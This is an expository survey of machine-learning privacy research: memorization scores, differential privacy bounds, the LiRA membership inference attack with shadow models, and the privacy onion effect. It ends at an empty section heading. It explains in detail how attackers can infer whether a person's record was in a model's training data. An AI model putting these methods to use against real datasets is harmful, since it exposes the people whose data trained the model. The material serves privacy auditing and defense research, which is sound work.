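# Counterfactual memorization and privacy: membership inference, the onion effect and forgetting

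## How leaving out one example measures memorization, and how differential privacy limits it

Counterfactual memorization measures how much a machine learning model depends on a single training example. In this sense, a model has memorized an example if it treats the example differently than it would have if only that example had been left out of training. This matters for privacy because outsiders can often observe the difference. Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on patient records and lets others query it. If the model responds to one patient's record differently than it would have without that record in training, someone with a copy of the record can work out that the patient was in the hospital's data. Security researchers call this a membership inference attack. Differential privacy, a guarantee that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits the difference by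 restricting how much any one example can change the outcome of training. Two findings from 2022 make it harder to assign each example a fixed level of risk. Removing the most vulnerable examples from a dataset makes others vulnerable, and the traces of an example can fade as training continues without it.

### The memorization score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the definition that most later work uses, for models that sort inputs into classes. Take a training set S and one example in it, which consists of an input x (a photograph, say) and a label y ("heron"). Training involves chance, since the starting weights are random, so two runs on the same data give two different models. Let p_in be the probability that a model trained on S gives x the label y, and let p_out be the same probability for a model trained on S without the example. The memorization score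 is

mem = p_in − p_out.

An ordinary photograph of a heron scores near 0, because models label it correctly whether or not they trained on it. A photograph of a heron labeled "bus" scores near 1 if models reproduce the wrong label only after training on it. Feldman counts a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5. The score, averaged over the training set and over random draws of that set, equals the gap between accuracy on training data and on fresh data. If training accuracy is 100% and test accuracy is 70%, the average score is therefore about 0.3.

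Computing the score directly requires retraining the model many times without the example. An estimate with standard deviation σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, and each example needs its own runs. For 50,000 examples and σ = 0.1, the total is about five million training runs.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) avoided this by using every trained model to score every example. They drew t random subsets of the training set, each holding m of the n examples, and trained one model on each subset. For any given example, the IN models are those trained on subsets that include it, and the OUT models are the rest. The share of IN models that give the example its training label estimates p_in, the share of OUT models that do so estimates p_out, and the first share minus the second estimates the score.

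Feldman and Zhang trained each model on a random 70% of the training examples. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and 4,000 each for the smaller image sets MNIST and CIFAR-100. Each ImageNet example was therefore included in the training data of about 1,400 models (IN) and left out for about 600 (OUT). With t models, the mean squared error of the estimated memorization scores is at most roughly 1/(0.3t) + 1/(0.7t), so the typical error is at most 0.05 with 2,000 models and 0.035 with 4,000. About 32% of ImageNet examples scored 0.3 or more.

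The estimator estimates the average score over random subsets of the data, which can differ from the original score on the full set. If an example has one close relative in the full set, that relative is missing from about 30% of the subsets, and the example will tend to look more memorized there. A larger m would bring the two scores closer but leave fewer OUT models to compare with.

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to text. They measured the share of a document's tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them, instead of whether the model gives the right label. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 language models, each on a random quarter of the documents. They then compared the models trained on a given document (IN) with those that weren't (OUT).

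### The attack hidden in the definition

Researchers study membership inference as a game. In the version in *Why Train More?* (Choi, Tople and colleagues, 2023), a challenger flips a fair coin to decide whether to train a model on a dataset S alone or on S plus an extra example z. The challenger then gives the model to an attacker, who guesses whether z was in the training set. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the attacker says "member" when z was in the training set, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the same probability when it was not. The attack advantage is TPR − FPR, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Because the coin is fair, the attacker guesses right with probability ½ + ½ × advantage.

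Now consider about the crudest attack there is: say "member" if the model gives x its training label y, and "non-member" otherwise. The TPR of this rule is the probability that a model trained with z outputs y, which is p_in. Its FPR is the probability that a model trained without z outputs y, which is p_out. So its advantage is p_in − p_out, exactly the memorization score. The best possible attack does at least as well as this one, and therefore

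mem ≤ advantage of the best attack.

An attacker can usually see more than whether the label is right. Suppose every model labels x correctly, but models trained on x (IN) do so with 99.9% confidence and models trained without it (OUT) with 80%. The memorization score is then 0, but an attacker who sees the confidence can always tell whether a model was trained on x. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) uses this kind of signal.

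Choi and colleagues prove their version of the inequality for a strong attacker, who knows the data distribution, the learning algorithm and the dataset S, and may even choose S. They assume that the randomness of training is independent of any randomness in the attack, and they define the advantage as the highest that any attacker in the permitted class can reach. The crude rule uses none of this knowledge. If the challenger draws S at random and keeps it secret, the same calculation gives the average of mem over the draws. But an outsider cannot tell which examples have high scores, so Choi and colleagues assume an oracle that can.

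They also looked for the link experimentally, in image sets where they mixed a small group of unusual images into a large ordinary one. Scores from standard outlier detectors correlated only weakly or moderately (0.55 at most) with how far apart the IN and OUT models were on an image. The memorization score tracked that distance better, but for this comparison they kept only the unusual images with memorization scores above 0.8, which probably makes the result look stronger than it is.

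### What differential privacy guarantees

Call two datasets neighbors if one of them is the other plus a single example. A training algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy (DP) if, for every pair of neighbors S and S′ and every set R of possible trained models,

Pr[A(S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ R] + δ.

The condition holds in both directions, since either dataset can play the part of S. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1 and the two probabilities nearly agree. The term δ allows a small chance of failure, and practitioners typically choose it below 1/n. With δ = 0 the guarantee is "pure" DP. For neural networks the usual method is DP-SGD, which clips the gradient of each example during training and adds random noise. (Some authors call two datasets neighbors when they differ by a swap of one example for another. The algebra below does not change.)

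The step from this definition to membership inference is short. Let R be the set of all models on which a given attack answers "member". Then Pr[A(S) ∈ R] is the TPR when S contains the example, Pr[A(S′) ∈ R] is the FPR when S′ is the same set without it, and the definition becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

For the crude rule, this becomes p_in ≤ e^ε · p_out + δ. Subtracting p_out from both sides bounds the memorization score: mem ≤ (e^ε − 1) · p_out + δ. Since p_out is at most 1, it follows that mem ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ. Feldman states this last bound for a weaker guarantee, label privacy for predictions, which protects only an example's label, and only against someone who sees the prediction on one input.

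Rearranging the inequality the other way gives a tighter bound. With δ = 0, p_out is at least e^(−ε) · p_in, so mem ≤ (1 − e^(−ε)) · p_in ≤ 1 − e^(−ε). *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2024) proves this bound for the memorization score. *That which we call private* (2019) had already derived the same bound for the advantage of any membership attack, with an extra term δ · e^(−ε) when δ is not zero.

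Neither derivation uses everything that DP provides. The guarantee also covers the models on which the attack answers "non-member", so 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, showed that these two constraints on the error rates, imposed for all neighbors and all sets R, are equivalent to (ε, δ)-DP. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, added the two together and solved for the advantage:

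TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

The crude rule is one possible attack, so the same limit applies to mem. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) handles the memorization score similarly, using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two datasets in the probability of any set R. This distance equals the advantage of the best attack. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) gives the limit in the equivalent form δ + (1 − δ) · tanh(ε/2) and shows that some private algorithm attains it, so ε and δ alone cannot give a tighter limit. For pure DP with ε = 1, the extreme case has p_out = 0.27 and p_in = 0.73.

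| Upper bound on mem under pure DP | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^ε − 1 | 0.105 | 1.72 | 2,980 |
| 1 − e^(−ε) | 0.095 | 0.63 | 0.9997 |
| (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) | 0.050 | 0.46 | 0.9993 |

At ε = 0.1, the tightest bound is about half of the others. At ε = 1, Feldman's bound exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out, as it does from ε = ln 2 (about 0.69) upward. The tightest bound still limits an attacker to 73% accuracy when an example is equally likely to be in or out of the training set, according to the conversion in *Bounding Membership Inference* (Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022). At ε = 8, none of the three bounds is useful in practice. Any protection a model has at that setting comes from how the training algorithm behaves on real data, and the formula cannot guarantee it. Ravikumar and colleagues found scores well below their bound in models trained with DP-SGD.

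### From an attack back to ε

The same inequalities run in reverse. If an attack has a known TPR and FPR against a training algorithm, then any ε for which the algorithm is (ε, δ)-DP must satisfy both

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR) and ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)).

If an example has p_in = 0.9 and p_out = 0.3, then mem = 0.6. With δ = 0, the first inequality gives ε ≥ ln(0.9/0.3) = ln 3, about 1.10. The second gives a stronger bound, ε ≥ ln(0.7/0.1) = ln 7, about 1.95. So no training algorithm with these two probabilities can be purely differentially private with ε below ln 7.

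The difference of 0.6 alone would have given a weaker lower bound on ε, because (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) reaches 0.6 at ε = ln 4, about 1.39. The score depends only on the difference between the two probabilities, so it contains less information than the pair. For example, the score is also 0.6 when p_in = 0.6 and p_out = 0, but then no finite ε satisfies pure DP, because the outcome can happen with the example and never happens without it.

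### Why a low score does not imply privacy

DP with a small ε forces every memorization score to be small, but small scores do not imply DP with a small ε. A score covers one event (the model outputs y on input x) on one dataset or random subsets of it, while DP constrains every set of outcomes on every pair of neighboring datasets, including datasets that nobody has collected. In the confidence example above, the score is 0 but the attack is perfect. Even for the single event that the score measures, the two probabilities can have a small difference and a large ratio. With p_in = 0.01 and p_out = 0.0001, the score is under 0.01, but pure DP would need ε of at least ln 100, about 4.6.

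If a training set contains many slightly different copies of a text, removing one changes almost nothing, so each copy has a low score even when the text can be extracted from the model. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports that near-duplicates in a small language model's training data greatly reduced an example's effect on its own prediction, although an outsider could still extract all or nearly all of the text. DP also protects repeated text less, because its guarantee covers one record at a time. By the calculation in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, two copies of a record can together shift a score by up to 0.63 under pure DP with ε = 1, compared with 0.46 for one copy.

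DP was never meant to stop membership inference that relies on general differences between members and non-members. If all the members come from one hospital and the non-members from elsewhere, an attacker can succeed by recognizing the hospital, and removing any one patient would not change that. Humphries and colleagues split datasets into members and non-members with a clustering algorithm and found that standard attacks could then reach perfect accuracy even against models trained with DP. The bound on the advantage holds when only z varies, or when members and non-members are drawn independently from the same distribution, but not when the two groups differ in other ways. This is not a flaw in DP, as Humphries and colleagues stress, but it means that successful membership inference is not always evidence of memorization.

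### What it costs to limit memorization

A small ε keeps every memorization score low, and Feldman argues that this must reduce accuracy. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a dataset of n examples will contain some of them exactly once. If the label of such an example can't be inferred from the rest of the data, a model can get it right only by memorizing it. If the subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, more of its members will appear later, and memorizing the example helps the model label them correctly. If the subpopulation is far rarer, the example is an outlier and memorizing it barely improves accuracy. One example is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so a learner must memorize outliers too if it is to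 get close to the best possible accuracy.

Feldman shows that the error of any algorithm exceeds the best achievable error by at least τ₁ times the expected number of lone examples it gets wrong, where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the dataset. He works out the case of 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 examples, with subpopulation frequencies that follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i). In this case, τ₁ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are alone in their subpopulation. With ten classes, an algorithm that does not fit these lone examples has an error about seven percentage points above the best achievable error of about 15%.

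Limiting memorization reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Feldman considers an algorithm that limits every memorization score to at most 0.5, which with ten classes adds as much error as label privacy at ε = ln 6, about 1.79. The extra error is about 0.015 for a group with 5,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, and about 0.035 for a group with as many subpopulations but only 10,000 examples. If the two groups share one training set, the smaller group's extra error is more than twice the larger group's.

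This argument assumes that the remaining data does not reveal the rare labels. The more it reveals them, the smaller the loss of accuracy. Evidence from real images supports the argument, though the effect is moderate. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet examples with memorization scores of 0.3 or more, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when they removed a random 32%. They also found 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the test set, whose correct classification depended markedly on particular memorized training images. For 1,298 of these, it depended on just one training image.

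*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, February 2026) analyzes how DP-SGD causes this loss of accuracy during training. In its model, each image consists of a clear signal for its class and a patch of noise whose pattern also depends on the class. A small two-layer network can classify by the signal or, when the signal is weak, by memorizing the noise patterns. Clipping shrinks the updates that memorize these patterns, and the added privacy noise disrupts what the network still memorizes. Both interfere less with learning the signal. The paper derives upper bounds on test error, and the bound for rare examples rises faster with the privacy noise than the bound for the data as a whole. Comparing upper bounds does not prove that the actual errors follow the same order. The paper also uses "memorization" to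 mean alignment with noise patterns, a looser notion than Feldman's score.

Their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion, however. Without DP, accuracy was nearly uniform across typical and atypical test images, but with DP-SGD at ε = 8 it was clearly lower on the atypical ones. At that ε the formal bound still allows a memorization score of 0.999, so accuracy on atypical examples was already falling at a setting where the guarantee barely limits memorization.

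## Detecting training examples with shadow models: the likelihood ratio attack

An attacker who sees a model's confidence can detect training examples that the memorization score misses. Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the obvious method is to call an example a member of the training set if its loss is below a fixed threshold. The loss is −ln p, where p is the model's confidence in the correct label. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested this rule on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They trained a model on 25,000 images and used another 25,000 as non-members. The rule's balanced accuracy, meaning its accuracy when half of the examples are members, was about 59%. But at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, its true positive rate (TPR) was 0%.

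The rule fails because some images are much easier than others. Any good model labels a clear photograph of a truck with near-total confidence, whether or not it trained on it. Only 48% of the images with the lowest 1% of losses were members, while all of those with the highest 1% were non-members. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that an image was in the training set, but a very high loss is strong evidence that it was not.

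Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should compare attacks by their true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, because a dangerous attack and a useless one can have the same average accuracy. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. Its balanced accuracy is 50.05%. An attack that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody has the same accuracy, but it reveals almost nothing about anyone.

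### A separate comparison for each example

LiRA replaces the common threshold with a comparison of two hypotheses for each example x: the model was trained on x, or it was not. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test at any given FPR uses the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Nobody can compute these probabilities for an entire neural network, so LiRA reduces the network to one number, its confidence in the correct label of x, and estimates how that number varies under each hypothesis.

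The attacker trains shadow models, which imitate the target model, on random samples of similar data. Half of them train on the example x (IN) and half do not (OUT). Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most datasets. Like Feldman and Zhang, they reused the same models for every example. They put each example in exactly half of the training sets.

The attacker next converts each confidence p to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, and losses are skewed too, but logits roughly follow a normal distribution. The attacker can therefore summarize the IN models by a mean and variance, and the OUT models by another mean and variance. The last step is to query the target model, convert its confidence to a logit z, and compute

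Λ = (density of z under the IN distribution) / (density of z under the OUT distribution).

If Λ exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker declares x a member.

Fitting normal curves lets the attack reach very low FPRs. With 128 OUT models, counting how many have a logit above z cannot resolve probabilities below 1/128, or about 0.8%. A fitted curve can estimate smaller probabilities, but the accuracy of those estimates depends on the logits being normal.

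Suppose the logits for some image have a mean of 5 under the IN models and 2 under the OUT models, both with standard deviation 1. These means correspond to confidences of about 99.3% and 88%. The target model gives z = 4.5, which is half a standard deviation from the IN mean and two and a half from the OUT mean. The ratio is

Λ = exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(−2.5²/2) = e³ ≈ 20.

The value is thus about 20 times as likely if the model was trained on the image. The two densities are equal at z = 3.5. An attacker who answers "member" above that point has a TPR of 93.3% and an FPR of 6.7%. The advantage is therefore 0.87, the highest possible using the logit alone. The memorization score is nevertheless tiny, at most 0.023, because about 97.7% of OUT models have a positive logit. A positive logit means that the correct label has more than half of the confidence, so the model predicts it.

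The choice of FPR matters for auditing. For the same image, raising the threshold to z = 5.09 lowers the FPR to 0.1% and the TPR to 46%. The advantage falls to about 0.46, but the lower bound on ε under pure DP, ln(TPR/FPR), rises from 2.6 to 6.1.

The full attack requires training new IN models for each new example the attacker wants to test. An offline variant avoids this by training only OUT models, ahead of time, and measuring how unusual the observed logit would be for a non-member. In the example, a non-member would have a logit of 4.5 or more only 0.6% of the time. But without IN models, the attacker doesn't know how much the logit changes when a model is trained on the image. If the IN mean were 2.1 instead of 5, the full ratio would be only about 1.3, but the offline result would still be 0.6%.

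### What LiRA finds

At an FPR of 0.1%, Carlini and colleagues obtained a TPR of 8.4% on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100. The best earlier attacks reached 2.2% and 7.4%. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, LiRA reached 1.4% against a small GPT-2 language model, barely above the earlier best of 1.1%.

They also added the parts of the attack one at a time on CIFAR-10:

| TPR at 0.1% FPR | OUT models only | IN and OUT models |
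|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all examples | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Separate threshold for each example | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| With logits | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| With normal distributions | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| With several queries per image | 7.1% | 8.4% |

The extra queries use mirrored and shifted copies of the image because the target model was also trained on such copies. Without separate thresholds, using logits and extra queries together raised the true positive rate to only 0.1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is no better than random guessing.

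LiRA did not need exact knowledge of the target model. It worked just as well when the shadow models' training data did not overlap with the target's, though its true positive rate (TPR) fell when the data came from a different source. Against one publicly available CIFAR-10 model, using shadow models with a different architecture reduced the TPR only from 5% to 4%.

To see which examples are most exposed, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They measured exposure as the distance between the IN and OUT means divided by the sum of the two standard deviations (1.5 in the worked example). Ordinary CIFAR-10 images mostly scored near 0. Correctly labeled ImageNet images of the same classes scored higher, CIFAR-100 images with random CIFAR-10 labels higher still, and CIFAR-10 images with random labels highest. This order is consistent with the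 account that models memorize outliers.

### Why a little noise can stop the attack

Carlini and colleagues then ran LiRA against small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. Without noise, the AUC was 0.674 with loose clipping and 0.527 with the tightest clipping they tried. Adding a small amount of noise brought it to between 0.517 and 0.527 at every clipping level, even though the provable ε was above 5,000. At that ε, the DP bounds on an attack's advantage are indistinguishable from 1.

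The protection still lowered accuracy. The loosely clipped network without noise reached 84%, while the networks with a little noise reached 63% to 77%.

*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes such results to two worst-case assumptions in DP, that the attacker already knows every record except the target's and that the dataset is the worst possible one. The paper defines a weaker guarantee, practical membership privacy, for an attacker who knows only that the n training records were drawn at random from a known pool of 2n. This is close to the setting in which researchers evaluate LiRA. The inequality has the same form as DP's, but its probabilities also average over the random draw, and it has its own parameter, here called ε̃. An attacker's chance of guessing correctly is then at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε̃)).

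Lowy and colleagues computed both parameters for the exponential mechanism, a private algorithm that picks one option from a list and favors those with low loss. In one simulation, ε was about 28.5 over all possible datasets but only 5 over datasets drawn from the given pool. Accounting for uncertainty about the other records gave an ε̃ of about 2.14, which still allows an attacker to be right 89% of the time. In another simulation, with two extreme outliers in the pool, an algorithm with ε = 10 had an ε̃ of 0.123, which limits the attacker to 53% accuracy.

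These simulations had only six training records, because the amount of computation grows exponentially with n. Lowy and colleagues expect the gap to widen in larger datasets, where the attacker is more uncertain. They also analyze the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normally distributed noise to a computed value, but neither analysis is a direct calculation for a neural network trained with DP-SGD. The explanation is therefore plausible for LiRA, but it does not account for the measured AUCs.

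Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) also point out, in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, that an average over a dataset can hide a complete breach of one person's privacy. They imagine a "name-and-shame" algorithm that outputs 1 if a particular person's record is in the data and 0 otherwise. That person has no privacy, but over a dataset of 50,000 records, no attack's TPR can exceed its FPR by more than 1/50,000, so the algorithm looks almost perfectly private. An AUC near 0.5 can hide the same kind of breach, whereas practical membership privacy avoids this problem because it must hold for each record in the pool.

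Aerni and colleagues therefore inserted canaries that imitate the most vulnerable examples, and measured the attack's success on those alone. They applied this test to five defenses that offer no formal guarantee, adapting LiRA to each, and found about ten times as much leakage as the usual evaluation showed. They also tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy, with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. Even so, DP-SGD protected the canaries better than all five defenses at similar accuracy. A small amount of noise therefore also helps protect the most exposed examples, though they are less safe than the low average AUCs suggest.

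### How reliable is a positive result?

LiRA's high scores on CIFAR-10 came from models that were extremely confident about their training data. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues reproduced that setup in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) and found that the average loss was 71 times higher on test images than on training images. The ratio fell to 1.9 when they regularized the models more strongly, using heavier distortion of the images, random deactivation of parts of the network (dropout), and a larger penalty on the weights. It fell to 1.4 when they also used transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on ImageNet.

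| CIFAR-10 | Original setup | Stronger regularization | With transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 93.6% | 94.1% | 97.0% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 10.3% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Precision if 10% are members | 92% | 73% | 37% |
| Precision if 1% are members | 51% | 22% | 5% |

Part of the fall in TPR is due to a weakness of standard LiRA. When the attacker estimated one variance for all examples instead of one for each, the TPRs after regularization and transfer learning were 3.5% and 0.8%. These are still much lower than in the original setup, and accuracy was higher.

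Carlini and colleagues had found the opposite, that more accurate CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack. But much of the variation in accuracy among their models came from the size and type of network, and larger networks were more vulnerable. When they kept the network fixed and distorted the training images more heavily, it became harder to attack, which agrees with the newer result. High accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of how vulnerable a model is.

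Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are members, and it depends on how common members are. If π is the share of members among the people an attacker tests, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the training set. With a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1%, the attack flags 100 members and 99 non-members. Its precision is therefore about 50%, compared with 1% for picking people at random. If half of the people were members, as in most evaluations, precision would be 99%.

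A stricter threshold improves precision, but an outside attacker has trouble setting one. Jebreel and colleagues note that earlier evaluations set the threshold using the target model's own members and non-members, which a real attacker can't identify. With 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.001% equals 0.25 false positives, so a threshold set this way allows none and precision is 100% by construction. Jebreel and colleagues instead took thresholds from the shadow models, as in the precision figures above. When these thresholds were set for an FPR of 0.001%, the regularized models' actual FPR averaged 0.033%. Precision averaged 67% when 1% of the examples were members, but varied widely between models.

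The flagged images also changed from one run to the next. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the procedure 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seeds. At an FPR of 0.001%, the attack flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 in every run, an overlap of 7.6%. The overlap is this low partly because there were 12 runs, and each added run can only shrink the set of images flagged every time and enlarge the set flagged at least once. Between two runs, the overlap averaged about 50%.

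Rankings were steadier, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between pairs of runs over all images. Choosing the top 2.24% of images in each run gave a common set of almost the same size, 368, but the overlap was 16%. Most of the images that dropped out of a top group fell only slightly below the cutoff. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that LiRA is better for ranking examples by risk than for picking out a small set of vulnerable ones from a single run.

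A low average TPR does not make a particular deployed model safe, because individual images can still be highly exposed. In a typical run, LiRA detected about 120 images in at least half of the models trained on them, with no false positives among the models not trained on them. No image met that standard in all 12 runs, so a single audit may not identify the images at risk in the next model.

### Large language models

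Running LiRA on a language model requires training many language models, so most researchers had used weaker attacks or very small datasets. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. Most of their attacks used 128 shadow models, and doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

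Under typical training conditions, with one pass through the data and about 20 tokens per parameter, the AUC stayed below 0.7 and did not rise steadily with model size. It was 0.699 for the model with 85 million parameters, 0.547 for 489 million and 0.553 for about 1 billion. In these runs, the amount of data grew with the model. When Hayes and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed, larger models were consistently more vulnerable. The AUC also rose with repetition, from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through the same data for a 140-million-parameter model.

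Predictions about individual texts were unstable here too. For many texts in the training set, the probability that LiRA would identify them as members was close to one half, and its standard deviation across random seeds and target models averaged 0.14.

LiRA was only moderately reliable even for the texts it ranked most likely to be members. Of the top 1,000 for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were in the training set. Half of all the candidates in this test were members. If only a tenth had been, the same threshold would have given a precision of about 22%.

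Hayes and colleagues also tried to extract the 713 texts by giving the model the first 50 tokens of each and measuring how likely it was to produce the next 50. None was practical to extract. For the easiest, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success. An attacker can therefore detect that a model trained on a text even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it.

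## The onion effect: removing vulnerable examples exposes others

LiRA's most confident detections come mostly from a small number of outliers. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found in *The Privacy Onion Effect* that deleting these outliers and retraining, an obvious defense, makes other, previously safe examples vulnerable. The effect is named after the layers of an onion because removing one layer of outliers exposes the next.

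### Deleting the 5,000 most vulnerable images

Carlini and colleagues first gave each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 a privacy score. They trained 200,000 models, each on a random half of the images, which took about 1,000 GPU-hours. An image's score is the share of models for which the LiRA attack correctly infers whether the image was in the training set. The attack advantage is twice this score, minus 1.

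They then deleted the 5,000 images with the highest scores, many of them atypical or mislabeled. They trained new models on the remaining 45,000 and ran LiRA again. The new models were at most two percentage points less accurate.

Before the deletion, the TPR was 1.5% at an FPR of 0.01%. On the 45,000 less vulnerable images alone it was 0.1%, which implies a TPR of about 14% on the other 5,000. After those 5,000 were deleted, the TPR was 0.6%, rather than the 0.1% expected if each image's risk were fixed.

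Removal still cut the average TPR by more than half, but the average would have fallen by a factor of 15 if the TPR for the remaining images had not changed. The whole benefit came from the absence of the deleted images. For the 45,000 that stayed, the TPR rose about sixfold. The effect also appeared on CIFAR-100.

In a separate test on CIFAR-100, removing vulnerable images did not make a membership inference attack less successful. *MIST* (2023), which proposes a defense against such attacks, reports an attack on AlexNet, an older image network, with a TPR of 25.65% at an FPR of 1%, or 5,130 detections among 20,000 members. The researchers then deleted 1,000 vulnerable images and retrained the network. If the attack had detected all 1,000 of them, 4,130 detections among 19,000 members would remain, a TPR of 21.7%. (The paper's figure is 20.65% because it still divides by 20,000.) After retraining,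 the TPR was 26.53%, slightly higher than before.

Carlini and colleagues explain the intuition with a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier. It separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Only the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, determine where it lies. Deleting any other example leaves the model unchanged, so an attacker can learn nothing about that example. But deleting the support vectors shifts the boundary, and the next-closest examples become the new support vectors. Neural networks work differently, so this is only an analogy.

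### Explanations that did not hold up

Carlini and colleagues tested several other explanations on CIFAR-10, including measurement noise. If the scores were noisy, some of the deleted images would have been in the top 5,000 by luck, and some truly vulnerable ones would have stayed in the dataset. But when they computed the scores from two separate sets of 100,000 models, the correlation was 0.9998, and 4,974 of the top 5,000 images were the same. Scores averaged over this many models are far more stable than single audits, which often flag different images from one run to the next.

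Deleting 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 hardest to attack, left LiRA's success almost unchanged, so the smaller dataset alone doesn't explain why the remaining images became more exposed.

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether the effect arises because a network has limited capacity for memorizing, so that deleting some outliers frees capacity for others. If so, new outliers should use up that capacity and protect the remaining images again. When they added 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with random labels to the reduced dataset, the 45,000 remaining images stayed about as vulnerable as before. The experiment did not vary the size of the network, but it does show that the effect depends on which outliers are in the training data, not only on how many.

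Duplicates were another possible explanation for the onion effect, because CIFAR-10 contains many near-identical images that make each other harder to attack. After Carlini and colleagues removed 5,275 duplicates from the dataset, some images became much easier to attack, but the onion effect remained.

Deleting 5,000 images at once could miss some that become outliers only after others have gone. In a last test, Carlini and colleagues therefore deleted 100 at a time and recomputed the scores after each of 50 rounds. The final result was almost identical, and more than 80% of the original 5,000 images were also among those deleted gradually.

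### Each example is hidden by a few neighbors

To find out which images protect a given target x′, Carlini and colleagues defined a privacy influence score for every other image x:

PrivInf(x ⇒ x′) = Pr[LiRA is right about x′ | the model trained without x].

A higher score means the attack on x′ works better when x is absent. Computing the score requires no extra training because about half of the existing models were trained without any given x. Carlini and colleagues then deleted the images with the highest influence on a target, retrained, and attacked the target again.

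"The Privacy Onion Effect" targeted ten images from the second layer of the onion, selecting those without duplicates whose attack advantage had risen most after the original deletion. Deleting all 5,000 outliers had raised their average advantage from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting just 25 images per target, chosen by influence, raised it to 0.64, more than half the full increase. In one case, deleting ten images raised LiRA's accuracy on the target from 66% to 81%.

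| Ten target images | Average advantage before | After deleting 25 chosen images |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Chosen at random | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Initially safe | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The second-layer images are extreme cases, because Carlini and colleagues picked them for their large increases. The effect on random images was much smaller. Initially safe images mostly stayed hard to attack, although the advantage reached 0.22 for some of them.

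This local effect explains why adding CIFAR-100 images did not restore protection, because they were too unlike the CIFAR-10 images to hide them. Duplicates are the clearest case of one image hiding another. For the five images most exposed by removing duplicates, deleting one or two copies raised the attacker's advantage by 0.42 on average. But a person cannot gain privacy by submitting the same record twice, because both copies would enter or leave the training set together, and an attacker can tell two copies from none more easily than one from none.

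A similar effect is likely when developers use private data only to choose public training data. In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) studied a method that scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image. Most private images were not the closest to any public image, so they had no direct influence on the scores. Deleting the closer ones would give some of these images influence and make them easier to detect. Another method, TRAK, averages over all the private examples, so no example prevents another from influencing the scores.

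### Audits and deletion requests

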